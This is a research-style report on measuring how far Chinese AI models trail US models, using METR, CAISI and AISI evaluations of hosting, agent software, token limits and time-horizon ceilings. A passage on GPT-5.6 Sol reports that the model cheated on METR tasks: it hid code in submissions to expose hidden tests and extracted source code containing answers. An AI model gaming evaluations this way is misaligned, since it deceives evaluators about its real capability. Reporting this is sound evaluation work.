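METR's page doesn't describe how it checked Novita AI. About 15% of the tasks in METR's current suite are public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Running a Chinese model on those tasks through both its developer's own service and an outside host would be an easy way to test whether the host lowers the model's score, without exposing any private tasks.

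CAISI avoided the problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. Its check against DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score rules out a badly broken set-up. But GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions, so it can't reveal faults that appear only when a model works through a long task with tools, and much of V4 Pro's shortfall came from tests of that kind.

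AISI also used outside hosts for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It says its set-up probably slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. V4 Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI retried those tasks. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered the model's score for a reason unrelated to its skill.

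### Agent software and token limits

The software around a model can favour one side too. METR mostly uses two general-purpose agents, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has the model propose and rate several actions at each step, then carries out the highest-rated one. Developers have their own agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If these made US models much stronger, a lag based on METR's agents would be too short.

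Models don't seem to perform better when run with software built for them. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. The study didn't include a Chinese model, so it can't show whether Kimi K2 Thinking would gain more from software built for it.

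METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect suggests how large such effects can be. METR ran five US models on the TH1.0 tasks with both. The last column converts each change into months, assuming a doubling time of 109 days.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Change | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | 0.3 |
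| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | 0.4 |

The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, so some of the other changes may be due to chance. On the enlarged suite, the differences almost vanished. If running conditions had lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon as much as the switch lowered GPT-4o's, its true horizon would be 89 minutes. Its first-to-cross lag would still be 6.7 months, and its interpolated lag would fall from 8.3 to 6.9 months.

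The other common restriction is a limit on how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may use on a task. A low limit would hurt models that reason at length. METR gave Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens, and raising it to 32 million with Claude Code barely changed the horizon.

AISI reran its narrow cyber tasks with the limit raised from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, and both Chinese models still matched the same US models. The rerun also added tasks, but if the lower limit had seriously held the Chinese models back, the effect would probably still have been visible. CAISI, which applies its own weighting to tokens, allowed 1 million per task on two of its agent tests and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Its evaluation doesn't include a rerun with a higher limit.

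Models with the same token limit can also cost very different amounts to run. AISI estimates that a simulated attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An equal dollar limit would have given V4 Pro about 70 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5. That would be the fairer test for a buyer, or for a defender worried about what an attacker can afford.

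### When the frontier is off the scale

The largest errors are now in measurements of US models. METR's current suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with ReAct. In some runs, the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

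The horizon depends almost entirely on how those runs are counted. The last column shows how much each choice would add to a lag calculated by the doubling-time rule at 89 days per doubling.

| How cheating runs count | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Added to the lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | – |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 7.8 |
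| As successes | Over 270 | Not given | Over 13 |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It believes, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, so it isn't a neutral choice.

This error carries over in full to lags estimated with the doubling-time rule, because the rule starts from the ratio between the Chinese model's horizon and that of today's leader. For a Chinese model with a two-hour horizon on TH1.1, the rule would give a lag behind GPT-5.6 Sol of 7.3 months if cheating counts as failure and more than 20 months if it counts as success. A backward-looking lag would be the same in both cases, because the model would be matched to o3, which has a horizon of 121 minutes.

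Even when models don't cheat, time-horizon estimates near the top of the task suite are much less stable than those in the middle. METR tried several defensible ways of analysing Claude Opus 4.6's results.

| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Taken off a lag based on the ratio (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1.9 |
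| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 2.2 |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min | 3.4 |

METR calls the correction for task lengths very uncertain, but it made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5. Using only private tasks usually moved those models' horizons by 5 to 10%. The US models that Kimi K2 Thinking could match were all released before Opus 4.5, so their horizons are among the more stable ones.

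A backward-looking lag is reliable only while the Chinese model is well below the ceiling. Suppose a new Chinese model had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1, the same as Opus 4.5, with an error of a factor of two. At the lower end, 160 minutes, it would match GPT-5, released in August 2025. At the upper end, 640 minutes, it would match Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those releases are six months apart, while the matches at the two ends of Kimi K2 Thinking's range are 9.5 months apart. The gap is smaller because the frontier now climbs faster, so the same error covers less time. For a model with a horizon of 10 hours, the upper end would be 20 hours, where METR has no reliable US horizon to match it with.
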